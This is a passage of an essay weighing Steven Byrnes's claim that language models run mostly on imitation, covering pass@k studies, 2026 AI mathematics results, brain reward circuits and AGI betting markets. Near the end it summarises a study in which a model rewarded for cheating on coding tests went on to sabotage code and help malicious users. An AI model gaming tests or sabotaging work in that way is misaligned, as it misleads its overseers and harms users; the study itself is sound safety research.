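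Andrej Karpathy wrote in a year-end review that models trained on verifiable rewards develop strategies that look like "reasoning", such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back and forth between them (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model might write that one substitution would leave an unsolvable equation, then drop it and try another. This is planning if the predicted consequence affects the choice, but not if the model had already settled on its answer and wrote the deliberation to match. Researchers can test this by editing the prediction and letting the model continue.

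A reasoning model that writes such forecasts and acts on them nearly meets Byrnes's minimal definition of model-based reinforcement learning. It still lacks a separate estimate of value that keeps correcting the forecasts, which is the critic's function in his actor-critic test.

### Mount Everest and the elephant

Byrnes distinguishes the routes differently. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he accepts that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice, but argues that imitation, meaning pretraining plus fine-tuning on demonstrations, matters far more.

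One of his arguments compares how much information reinforcement learning and pretraining provide. A pass-or-fail reward at the end of a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one bit, while every token in pretraining carries some information, perhaps a bit or more. On those figures, reinforcement learning supplies about a ten-thousandth as much information per token, so even if it used half the computing power, it might account for only 0.01% of the information the model gets from training.

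Several readers objected that bits differ in importance. A general habit of checking one's work might take little more information than the name of a bakery's best pastry, yet improve thousands of answers. Another reader asked why companies would devote a fifth or more of their training compute to something so inefficient. Byrnes responded by rewording a heading about what each hour of computing contributes, replacing "capabilities" with "information content". The correction is sensible, but it makes the argument less relevant to ability.

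He also measures how far each stage raises the chance of success. In his made-up example, a random network would complete a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%:

imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

This measure has some merit, since a random network would never earn a first reward. But under it, whichever stage comes first gets a lot of credit for raising the probability of success from one negligible value to another. All the practical benefit to a user may come from the last ten bits.

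Byrnes cites an interpretability study, co-authored by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did teach it new moves. Byrnes also argues that reward has not transformed these models, because their chains of thought are still mostly readable. The reward depends only on the answer, so in his view such a transformation would have made the chains of thought drift into gibberish.

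A reader replied that mathematicians have new ideas and still write them down in familiar words. Byrnes agreed that readable text leaves room for some novelty, but not for a total transformation. He said that a teenager who mastered advanced number theory would write notes that her younger self couldn't follow at all. This is a reasonable comparison of how much the ideas change, but it is little evidence of how much ability a model gains, because a small change in which idea the model tries first can decide whether it solves a problem.

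### The pass@k dispute

A more direct test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a single problem on which each try succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%. A model that solves it 90% of the time scores much higher on a single try but almost the same over 256. So a large gain in single-try scores doesn't necessarily mean the model has gained a new ability.

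In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek had observed the same reversal in a 2024 paper, but Yue and colleagues made the general claim that the training makes a model favour reasoning paths it could already find and lose some others.

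An invented set of 100 problems shows how curves can cross:

| | Chance per try | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% on all 100 | 2% | 99.4% |
| After | 90% on 80 problems, 0% on 20 | 72% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model covers more problems once it has about 80 tries at each.

Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to rule this out. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if a second model judged both its reasoning and its answer correct. On that measure, the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead at every k on several tests.

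Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA disputed the claim in a different way in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a wide mix of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than most earlier experiments, and reported that it solved some problems the base model never did. It is difficult to establish that a model never solves a problem, because one that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%.

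Byrnes has a different doubt about ProRL. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row. If the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰, too rarely for anyone to observe. If the trained model gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call this a new solution pathway, because the base model could already take every step.

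But the same argument would wrongly imply that AlphaZero had the ability to beat a grandmaster before any training, because it began by playing at random and so had some chance of playing each right move. The comparison needs a limit on the number of tries. If the limit is 256, the base model can't solve the 20-step problem, and reinforcement learning made it solvable. Byrnes would answer that most of the improvement still came from imitation, which raised the chance of getting each step right to 10%. Both descriptions are correct, and the term "new ability" doesn't distinguish between them.

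The dispute remains unsettled for frontier models. In his 2026 post, Byrnes lists two other ways researchers got comparable results from pretrained models without reinforcement learning: a cleverer sampling method, and a majority vote among copies with randomly perturbed weights. He warns against relying on any of these studies, since all used open models and are now out of date. When a reader asked whether anyone had run the 1,000-try test on a 2026 frontier base model, nobody in the discussion could point to an example. Companies rarely release such models. They may also have humans or models add hints until an attempt succeeds, then train on the transcript with the hints removed. This is partly imitation and partly reinforcement learning, and a pass@k curve cannot show how much each contributed.

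### The mathematics of 2026

By the end of 2026, language models had produced hundreds of mathematical results that went beyond existing human knowledge, though people contributed more to some than to others. Such results should be hard to produce if the models mostly reproduce human reasoning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes wrote that imitation brings powerful abilities quickly but has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge.

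Some were existing methods applied to new problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a proof by ChatGPT that began with a formula well known in neighbouring fields. The mathematician Terence Tao told the magazine that everyone who had previously worked on the problem started with the same standard moves, but the model didn't. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, relied on an approach called forcing, which Scientific American credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

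Others seem to contain more. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an employee told Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but while trying it improved a longstanding bound on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

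On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on more than 370 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, with little human guidance on most of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

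The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an internal Claude model to prove it and the generalised version for a related family of functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between this work, which took months of repeated, expert-guided effort, and OpenAI's single prompts.

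Alpöge describes in unusual detail what he and Claude each contributed. He had a toy problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis by building an object with repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude turned to theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another, and applied them in a chain. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about 100 lifts for primes up to 10,000. Alpöge found this astonishing, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in areas where he has little mastery.

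Nobody had written this proof down, so no model could have copied it. If "existing human knowledge" is taken literally, the proof shows that the limit Byrnes described doesn't exist. The result doesn't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning, because people outside Anthropic can't examine the model before and after that training.

### What the proof checker contributed

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It ran to about 17 million lines, and a prose version, which he considered unreadable, exceeded 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after confirming that it compiled, proved the right statement and passed several independent checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026)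 separately checked 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) on which the theorems depend. If each declaration had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 77%.

Without a proof checker, an argument this long would have been nearly worthless. This fits the earlier calculation about compounding errors and Byrnes's observation that people did mathematics for centuries without proof checkers. In fields that lack them, a language model has no comparable protection against errors.

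But checking doesn't account for everything, since Lean can reject a false step but can't propose the √X. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with checkable code, though automatic checks may still have played a large part in training the model that wrote them. A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one.

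### New results and new concepts

Byrnes replies to results like these that mathematicians who study a language model's proof learn something new in the way one learns a stranger's name. They can follow the proof within their existing framework once they have the right background, which human textbooks can supply. He was thinking mainly of the counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. He contrasts this kind of learning with the roughly 200 years in which people went from having no number theory to the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. AlphaZero started from nothing and surpassed centuries of human ideas about Go in days. In his view, reinforcement learning on language models takes in the whole structure of human ideas by imitation and then "tweaks it a bit at the end".

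The Riemann proof fits this reply in one respect. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, all of which people developed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists components that specialists would recognise, such as Galois representations and bounds of a type that goes back to Kenkichi Iwasawa, alongside the very long chains of lifts.

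It fits less well in another respect, because specialists haven't picked up this proof as easily as they would a stranger's name. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove. Some of the difficulty was the proof's length. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Once mathematicians understand the chains of lifts, it will be clearer whether they are a clever use of known objects or the start of a new theory.

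Byrnes had already allowed for something like this in a February 2026 interview. He thought a language model on the verge of a new mathematical concept, as people once were with schemes (a basic notion of modern algebraic geometry), might well find it. But he denied, as in his argument about fixed weights, that the model could then spend months building on a concept held only in its context window.

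### From a plateau to particular limits

He used to say that language models would plateau, but in the same interview he said that was never the right term, because it implies that they stop improving at everything. He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims that there are particular abilities in which language models will never equal the human brain or the kind of AI he expects to come after them.

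Byrnes describes the missing ability as a kind of "figuring things out" that people can do, especially over long periods. He finds it tricky to turn this into predictions about real events. He is confident that language models will never invent science and technology centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy. He leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity, but he wants more people to work on that risk.

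The new claim is easier to defend than the old one because no list of solved problems can refute it, including the mathematics of 2026. But it is much less useful for predicting what next year's models will do. A language model could still provide evidence against it by working alone for months on a subject it had opened up itself, with its later theorems depending on concepts from its earlier ones. The Riemann proof is not such a case, because it took weeks of work with an expert who knew where to look.

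## Where the reward comes from in brains and in language models

In Byrnes's account, the brain's rewards come from the Steering Subsystem, an innate module consisting mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two subsystems* he compares its rules to the lines in tax software that attach extra forms for clients in certain states. One rule might give a cold animal goosebumps, and another might make food more rewarding, lower fertility and dull pain when the animal is undernourished. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status because they have similar learning machinery but different reward rules.

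Programmers also write reward rules for language models, so an innate reward module can distinguish brain-like AGI from language-model-based AGI only if the brain's module differs from those rules in some important way.

### How a fixed circuit could respond to an abstract thought

Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed. The Asterisk essay on Byrnes uses this example to show that such reactions are hard to explain, because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of a scientist and genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent one.

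Byrnes's solution is a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors and places mainly in and around the striatum. Each learns to predict one built-in signal, such as tears, goosebumps or valence (how good or bad the current thought is overall). Suppose someone downstairs feels cold:

1. The cortex produces the thought of fetching a sweater from upstairs.
2. The Thought Assessors use the cortex's activity to predict which built-in signals will follow, and one of them supplies a guess at the valence.
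3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about temperature, pain and hunger, and sets the actual valence.
4. A positive valence strengthens the thought, and the person climbs the stairs. A negative one would suppress it, and the cortex would try another.
5. Any gap between the predicted and actual signals trains the predictors.

Byrnes suspects that the third step can work like a weighted average:

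valence = (1 − w) × learned guess + w × built-in reading

While the person is climbing the stairs, nothing pleasant has happened yet, so w is near 0 and the built-in circuit lets through a guess of, say, 0.6. Once the sweater is on, the brainstem's own sensors supply a reading of 0.9 and w rises to 1. The error of 0.3 raises the guess for next time. For most of the climb, therefore, the signal that keeps the person going is a learned estimate.

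An experiment with salt suggests why the brain needs the built-in circuit as well. Rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of intensely salty water. When researchers later made them salt-deficient, the rats approached the lever at once, before they had ever tasted the salt in that state. *Reward Bases* (2024) explains this with a model that learns a separate value Vᵢ for each type of reward and weights it by the body's current need mᵢ:

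value = Σ mᵢVᵢ

If the lever's salt value is 0.8, changing the need from −1 to +1 changes the lever's worth from −0.8 to 0.8 with no new learning. A learner that stored only the lever's total value would have to taste the salt again to find out that the value had changed.

Some built-in rewards also depend on learned content. According to Asterisk, dopamine neurons in a young songbird respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from an older bird's song. Genes may supply the rule that the young bird should match the older bird's song, but it has to memorise that song first.

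### Loneliness, hunger and parenting in mice

Experiments on mice show that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus can drive specific wants. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated female mice from their siblings for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought at reunion. In one small region, some neurons were active during isolation and stopped firing when the mouse had company again, while others did the reverse.

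The researchers then used light to control these cells. Switching on the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided the chamber where this happened, which suggests the neurons' activity is unpleasant. Switching the neurons off made isolated mice seek less contact. The reunion neurons connect to a midbrain area that supplies dopamine to the striatum, where dopamine levels rose when the mice met. Switching off the reunion neurons didn't prolong the mice's socialising, which fits less well with the other results, but the method may have missed many of the relevant cells.

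The circuit relies heavily on touch. After isolated mice ran thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, they sought less contact with other mice, whereas a bare tunnel made no difference. Soft touch also inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons. Since cloth can partly substitute for other mice, the circuit probably doesn't contain a concept of companionship, as Byrnes would expect if it were a simple built-in rule.

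Hunger works less directly. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated the neurons that produce hunger and found no sustained dopamine release until food appeared. The food then triggered much more dopamine release than usual, while the response to cocaine shrank. The hunger neurons had roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine cells, from 1.32 to 0.62 per second. The dopamine response to unfamiliar chocolate pellets was modest at first and grew once the mice had experience with them. So the built-in need affected how rewarding food was, but the mice had to learn that these pellets were food.

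*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews work on two populations of neurons that inhibit each other. One promotes care of pups and the other promotes attacks on them, and an animal's reproductive state shifts the balance. But Jamieson and Kohl reject the idea of a fixed control system. Hormones and social experience reshape these circuits over hours to weeks, and the wider network includes the amygdala and cortex.

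Byrnes can accept much of this because he allows the Steering Subsystem to have adjustable settings. A hypothalamic circuit that learned an entirely new rule would be harder for him to accept. These experiments were done in mice, so his view that similar cell groups underlie human friendship and justice is an extrapolation.

### Whether every human motive starts there

Byrnes believes that all human desires come directly or indirectly from this reward function. He thinks a hunger striker has one innate drive competing with another, even if the striker feels that reason is resisting instinct. He asks why the striker cares about freedom rather than ironing creased banknotes. Any answer raises the same question again, until the answer is that something simply feels good or bad. This argument gives a reason to think some motives are basic, but it doesn't show that they all come from the hypothalamus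 and brainstem, or that a person's basic motives never change.

Psychologists usually divide rewards into primary rewards, such as food, which satisfy bodily needs, and secondary rewards, such as money, which gain value through learned links to primary ones. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that people also use a third class, whose value comes from their current goal. They can decide in advance that an unfamiliar outcome will count as success and then learn from it without pairing it with an established reward.

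Byrnes could answer that people adopt such goals out of curiosity or to please the experimenter, and that both motives may stem partly from innate drives. That is plausible, but someone can propose a hidden drive behind almost any goal. To test this explanation, researchers would have to name the drive beforehand and show that weakening it also weakens learning from the new outcome.

Dopamine does more than signal reward, so it doesn't settle the matter. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes a dopamine signal in mice that strengthens repeated links between a sound and an action, regardless of the action's value.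 This signal alone can't teach a mouse to seek reward, but it can turn a choice first learned through reward into a stable habit. These findings count against the idea that reward directly drives all learned behaviour. They don't refute Byrnes's claim about desires, and his theory already includes many dopamine signals with different functions.

### Rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models use several sources of reward, often in the same training run. A preference model, the network that learns from comparisons of answers, gives each answer a score r. Training fits the scores to the formula

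P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the preference model predicts that a judge will pick A about 73% of the time. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek describes training a helpfulness model on about 66,000 pairs judged by its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

Other companies write principles for an AI to apply. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the model compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, one of which forbade opening with praise for the user. Moonshot kept updating the model's judgement using results from tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, a document about how it should think and behave, to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

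Automatic checkers need no judge for each answer. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and weights behind *Olmo 3* (2025), so outsiders can read its reward functions directly:

| Task | How Olmo 3's training computes the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Software checks whether the answer is equivalent to a reference answer |
| Code | Software runs the program on test cases |
| Following instructions | A function checks each constraint, such as a word limit |
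| Open-ended chat | Another language model gives a score from 0 to 1 |

The first three are reward code that programmers have written. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes predicts that a researcher told to build a money-making AI by reinforcement learning would write a reward function that reads a bank balance. A function that returns 1 when a program passes its tests is similar. So having a reward function does not alone separate brain-like AGI from language models.

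The rewards used to train language models don't always depend only on the final answer. DeepSeek's engineers found that R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so for R1 they added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This weakens Byrnes's argument that readable chains of thought show how little reinforcement learning has changed a model, because R1's engineers rewarded readability.

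### Stricter versions of the feature

A narrower version of this feature would require the reward to be built in, not learned from human judgements. Preference models and AI judges would fail this test, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero would pass, since all its reward came from fixed rules for accuracy and format. Byrnes's own AGI might fail, because he thinks it may need a drive to pay attention to human speech, and that a classifier for detecting speech would be easy to build with today's tools. Such a classifier is usually a network trained on people's labels.

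Another option is to require that the system keep learning from reward throughout its life. Adult animals meet this requirement because dopamine continues to shape their learning, while a deployed language model with fixed weights does not. But this mostly repeats the requirement for online lifelong learning, which engineers can add to a language model, as Cursor's regularly retrained autocomplete shows.

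The requirement would also exclude MuZero once its training ends. Yet in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that, for safety, brain-like AGI has more in common with MuZero than with language models. He also doesn't expect every innate drive to last for life. He thinks an AGI needs built-in curiosity early on, but could later seek information because it has learned that information is useful.

In the most promising version of the distinction, all of a brain-like system's goals come from reward. This would separate a brain, as Byrnes describes it, from a language model that acquired human-like goals by imitation.

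### Setting the reward to zero

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes imagines fixing MuZero's reward at zero. He says the program would emit random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. He is essentially right, because every position would have the same value and the search would have no basis for ranking moves. MuZero would also learn nothing useful about the game, because its model is trained only to predict rewards, values and the moves its search favours.

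DreamerV3 is a better stand-in for a brain here, because part of its training is predicting what it will observe. If its reward were always zero, it would keep learning how its world works, but its actor wouldn't learn to pursue any goal. Similarly, Byrnes agrees with the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins that a cortex without a Steering Subsystem would have a model of the world but no goals.

By contrast, if a developer applies GRPO to a pretrained language model but gives every attempt a reward of zero, the average reward is also zero, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The model can still write a persuasive letter or work towards the end of a proof.

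Byrnes's explanation is that pretraining turns predictions of text directly into behaviour. People don't work this way, because predicting speech means expecting sounds, while speaking requires commands to the mouth and larynx. People also copy selectively, whereas a pretrained model will continue any text it is given. The purposes in its text therefore vary with the author it is imitating, and the model needn't have a lasting goal of its own.

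The comparison is somewhat lopsided, though, because zero reward takes away MuZero's only source of guidance but leaves the language model with everything it learned from text. A language model with neither reward nor pretraining would produce random tokens. A game-playing network can also act purposefully without reward. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its earlier Go program, to predict human experts' moves, and the network picked the expert's move 57% of the time before any reinforcement learning. The zero-reward test therefore shows whether a system has learned by imitation, which either kind of system could do.

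For a language model that has gone through reinforcement learning, both sources matter. Many methods penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities p₀. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible result is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The pretrained model gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%, and only the second earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, training raises the second answer to 45%, and with β = 0.1, to 99.96%. If every reward is zero, the probabilities stay at 90% and 10% whatever β is. If the second answer had started at one in a trillion, even the weaker penalty (β = 0.1) would raise it only to about two in a hundred million.

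The zero-reward test gives the same result however much reinforcement learning a company does, because the test removes the effect of that training. The more reward shapes the finished model, the less informative the result is about that model. Some recent training runs, including Olmo 3's, have no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so reward can change the model more.

Rewarding one behaviour can also produce others that were never rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in environments where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users in other settings. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the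 model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The effect of the reward on the model's apparent goals thus depended on what cheating meant in context, and the model had learned such meanings mainly from text.

### How much training goes to reinforcement learning

Leading companies rarely publish a full breakdown, but figures from 2025 show a wide range. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 and R1-Zero, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had spent on the underlying model. In December it said that DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training, most of which was reinforcement learning, had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. The Allen Institute extended Olmo 3's reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs:

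21 × 24 × 224 ≈ 113,000 GPU-hours

That is about 8% of the roughly 1.4 million the original model took, and is in addition to the reinforcement learning already included in that total. At the high end, xAI said in July 2025 that it had run Grok 4's reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, which would make reinforcement learning about half of the two combined.

Computing time is only a rough guide to how much training changes a model. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on generating attempts and makes relatively few weight updates. Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in the models they examined. This finding supports Byrnes's view that the starting model remains important.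 But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so the finding doesn't show that reward contributes little to the model's goals.

In that post, Byrnes estimated that imitation accounted for 99% of a language model's competent behaviour. He called the number a guess and said it might stop being true as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards grew. He kept his view about imitation in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), and a reader objected that studies from when reinforcement learning was a smaller part of training should now count for less.

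The objection is fair, but the growing share doesn't by itself make language models more like Byrnes's account of the brain. He argues that for language models to go far beyond human knowledge, they would have to rely on reward so heavily that the human-like motives they had imitated would fade. The same reader suggested that those motives might instead guide what the model becomes, since reward would be acting on a system that already had them. The experiment on cheating gives some support to this, because what the model had learned from text affected how reward changed it.

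## Whether "which comes first?" has a definite answer

A model that gets its early motives from text and then trains heavily on reward doesn't clearly belong to either route. People who bet on the future of AI run into this problem early, because a bet needs a written rule for deciding who has won.

### Rules for settling a bet

On Manifold, people bet play money on user-written questions, and a question's price works as a rough probability. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% on 23 February 2026, down from 51% three weeks earlier. A model counts as a transformer if it moves information between tokens mainly through attention. Recurrent networks and designs like Mamba don't count. A model that combines attention with one of these designs counts as a transformer if its attention layers have more parameters in total than the other layers that move information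 between tokens. For example, a model with ten attention layers of 200 million parameters each and thirty Mamba layers of 50 million each would count as a transformer, by 2 billion parameters to 1.5 billion, although three-quarters of those layers are Mamba.

If the details are secret, the question's author relies on the developers' description of the model. If several models work together, the author consults technical sources and judges the model that does most of the reasoning and planning.

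Even this line is thinner than it looks. The rule counts linear attention, a cheaper variant, as attention. In its simplest form, the output at position t is

yₜ = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · qₜ)

where the sum runs over every position i up to t, vᵢ is the content at position i, and kᵢ · qₜ measures how relevant it is to position t. A network can get exactly the same output by keeping a running state:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, yₜ = Sₜqₜ

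That is a recurrence, and it closely resembles Mamba's update. The rule puts one on each side.

The rule also leaves out all four features of the brain-like route. A transformer can start from random weights and never see human text, keep changing its weights while it acts, serve as actor, critic and world model, and get its reward from fixed code. Such a system would resolve the question as YES, while a Mamba network trained only to predict text and then frozen would resolve it as NO. Someone who shares Byrnes's forecast therefore has no obvious side to bet on.

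Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* comes closer to his claim. It resolves YES if some architecture would "unambiguously" count as both a language model and AGI, and could be trained and run with all the computing power the world had when the question opened. Traders objected that it could hardly ever resolve NO, since someone would have to show that no such architecture exists. One trader proposed a fixed transformer that would run in a loop and work through every possible program a little at a time, including any program that is an AGI. The author then added that a system that takes 1,000 years to answer doesn't count.

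Most of the other disputes were about what counts as a language model. A trader asked about AutoGPT, which has programmed memory and control steps but calls a language model to write its plans. Someone else doubted that OpenAI's agents were unambiguously language models, arguing that a car isn't just a motor with seats. There were also questions about models that handle images and about a future design that is "transformerish" but meaningfully different. If people disagree, the author will defer to a vote among Manifold users, so the result may depend on how people use the term by then.

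The price on Manifold rose from 48% in December 2024 to 75% by April 2025, and was 74% in June. These swings took little play money, since a single bet of 500 units once moved the price from 40% to 65%. The author also warned of a bias towards YES among people who don't fear AGI, because a YES would probably pay out sooner.

Barnett (2020), in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, put a broader question to the forecasting site Metaculus. In November 2025, the community forecast was 95%, from 274 people. An earlier version of the page showed the same median but a mean of 84.8%, so some forecasters must have given much lower numbers. But deep learning covers language models, MuZero, LeCun's design and probably Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which he calls a special case of machine learning in *Foom & Doom 2*, so a forecaster could agree with the 95% and have no opinion about the two routes.

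Small changes in wording move the numbers a lot. Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving AGI?*, which closes in 2030, stood at 19% in May 2026. Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* stood at 31% that February. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* offers four answers, and in May 2026 the traders, only nine of them, split like this:

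| What gets to AGI | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Transformers, by scaling | 7% |
| Breakthroughs that build on transformers | 50% |
| Another kind of large foundation model | 5% |
| A new paradigm | 38% |

All these prices predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so they are better evidence about how the questions are worded than about the chances.

Manifold's *By the time we reach AGI, will backpropagation be used* depends on which learning algorithm AGI uses. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the loss. If AGI used a method that relied on local error signals instead, the question would resolve as NO. The question is relevant to Byrnes's claim that the cortex runs an undiscovered learning algorithm, but it doesn't cover reward and imitation, which matter most to his argument about safety.

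### Vague, both or neither

"Which comes first?" can lack a definite answer because its terms are vague. If Agüera y Arcas is right that AGI arrived with the first large language models, then language-model-based AGI came first. If an AGI must be able to build a billion-dollar company without human help, as Byrnes thinks, neither kind exists yet. "Language model" is equally vague. Byrnes uses it for a broad class that includes image input, reinforcement learning, tools and surrounding software, while a reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, thinks that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". Byrnes and this reader could agree about every part of the first AGI and still disagree about whether it was based on a language model.

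Even with sharper terms, one system could belong to both classes. A system counts as a language model because of how its training began, while Byrnes's shorter test is about how a system plans and learns from reward. If the first AGI met both criteria, the two classes would arrive together.

The first AGI could also belong to neither class. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes Ineffable Intelligence. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research, raised more than $1 billion for it in April. He wants superintelligence to emerge from experience and play, without imitation of human data. If his system reached superintelligence without learning a model of the world, and its weights stopped changing after training, it would be neither a language model nor much like the brain as Byrnes describes it. A brain emulation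 would also belong to neither class, since Byrnes excludes emulation from brain-like AGI.

Some outcomes would still give a clear winner. If a frozen transformer whose abilities came almost entirely from human text built the billion-dollar company, the language-model route would have come first under any reasonable rule. Some philosophers treat a vague statement as definitely true when it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise. By that standard, whether the question has a definite answer depends on which system reaches AGI first, and nobody knows that yet.

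### One hybrid under four rules

In a hypothetical hard case, engineers pretrain a transformer on human text and make three copies. They train one to propose actions, one to predict each action's results, and one to estimate future reward. A few lines of fixed code compute the reward from a company's bank balance. For each decision, the system proposes eight actions, predicts their results and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Every few minutes it updates its weights on what has just happened. After some years it becomes the first AI to build a billion-dollar company without human help.

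The table shows how this hybrid and four real systems score on the four features. A system gets 1 if it has a feature, ½ if it has it partly or disputably, and 0 if it lacks it. The figures in brackets apply if a system trained on human text doesn't count as learning from scratch.

| | Learns from scratch | Lifelong learning | Model-based RL | Innate reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
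| Pretrained-only language model | 1 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0) |
| Reasoning agent of 2026 | 1 (0) | ½, if its notes count | ½ | ½ | 2½ (1½) |
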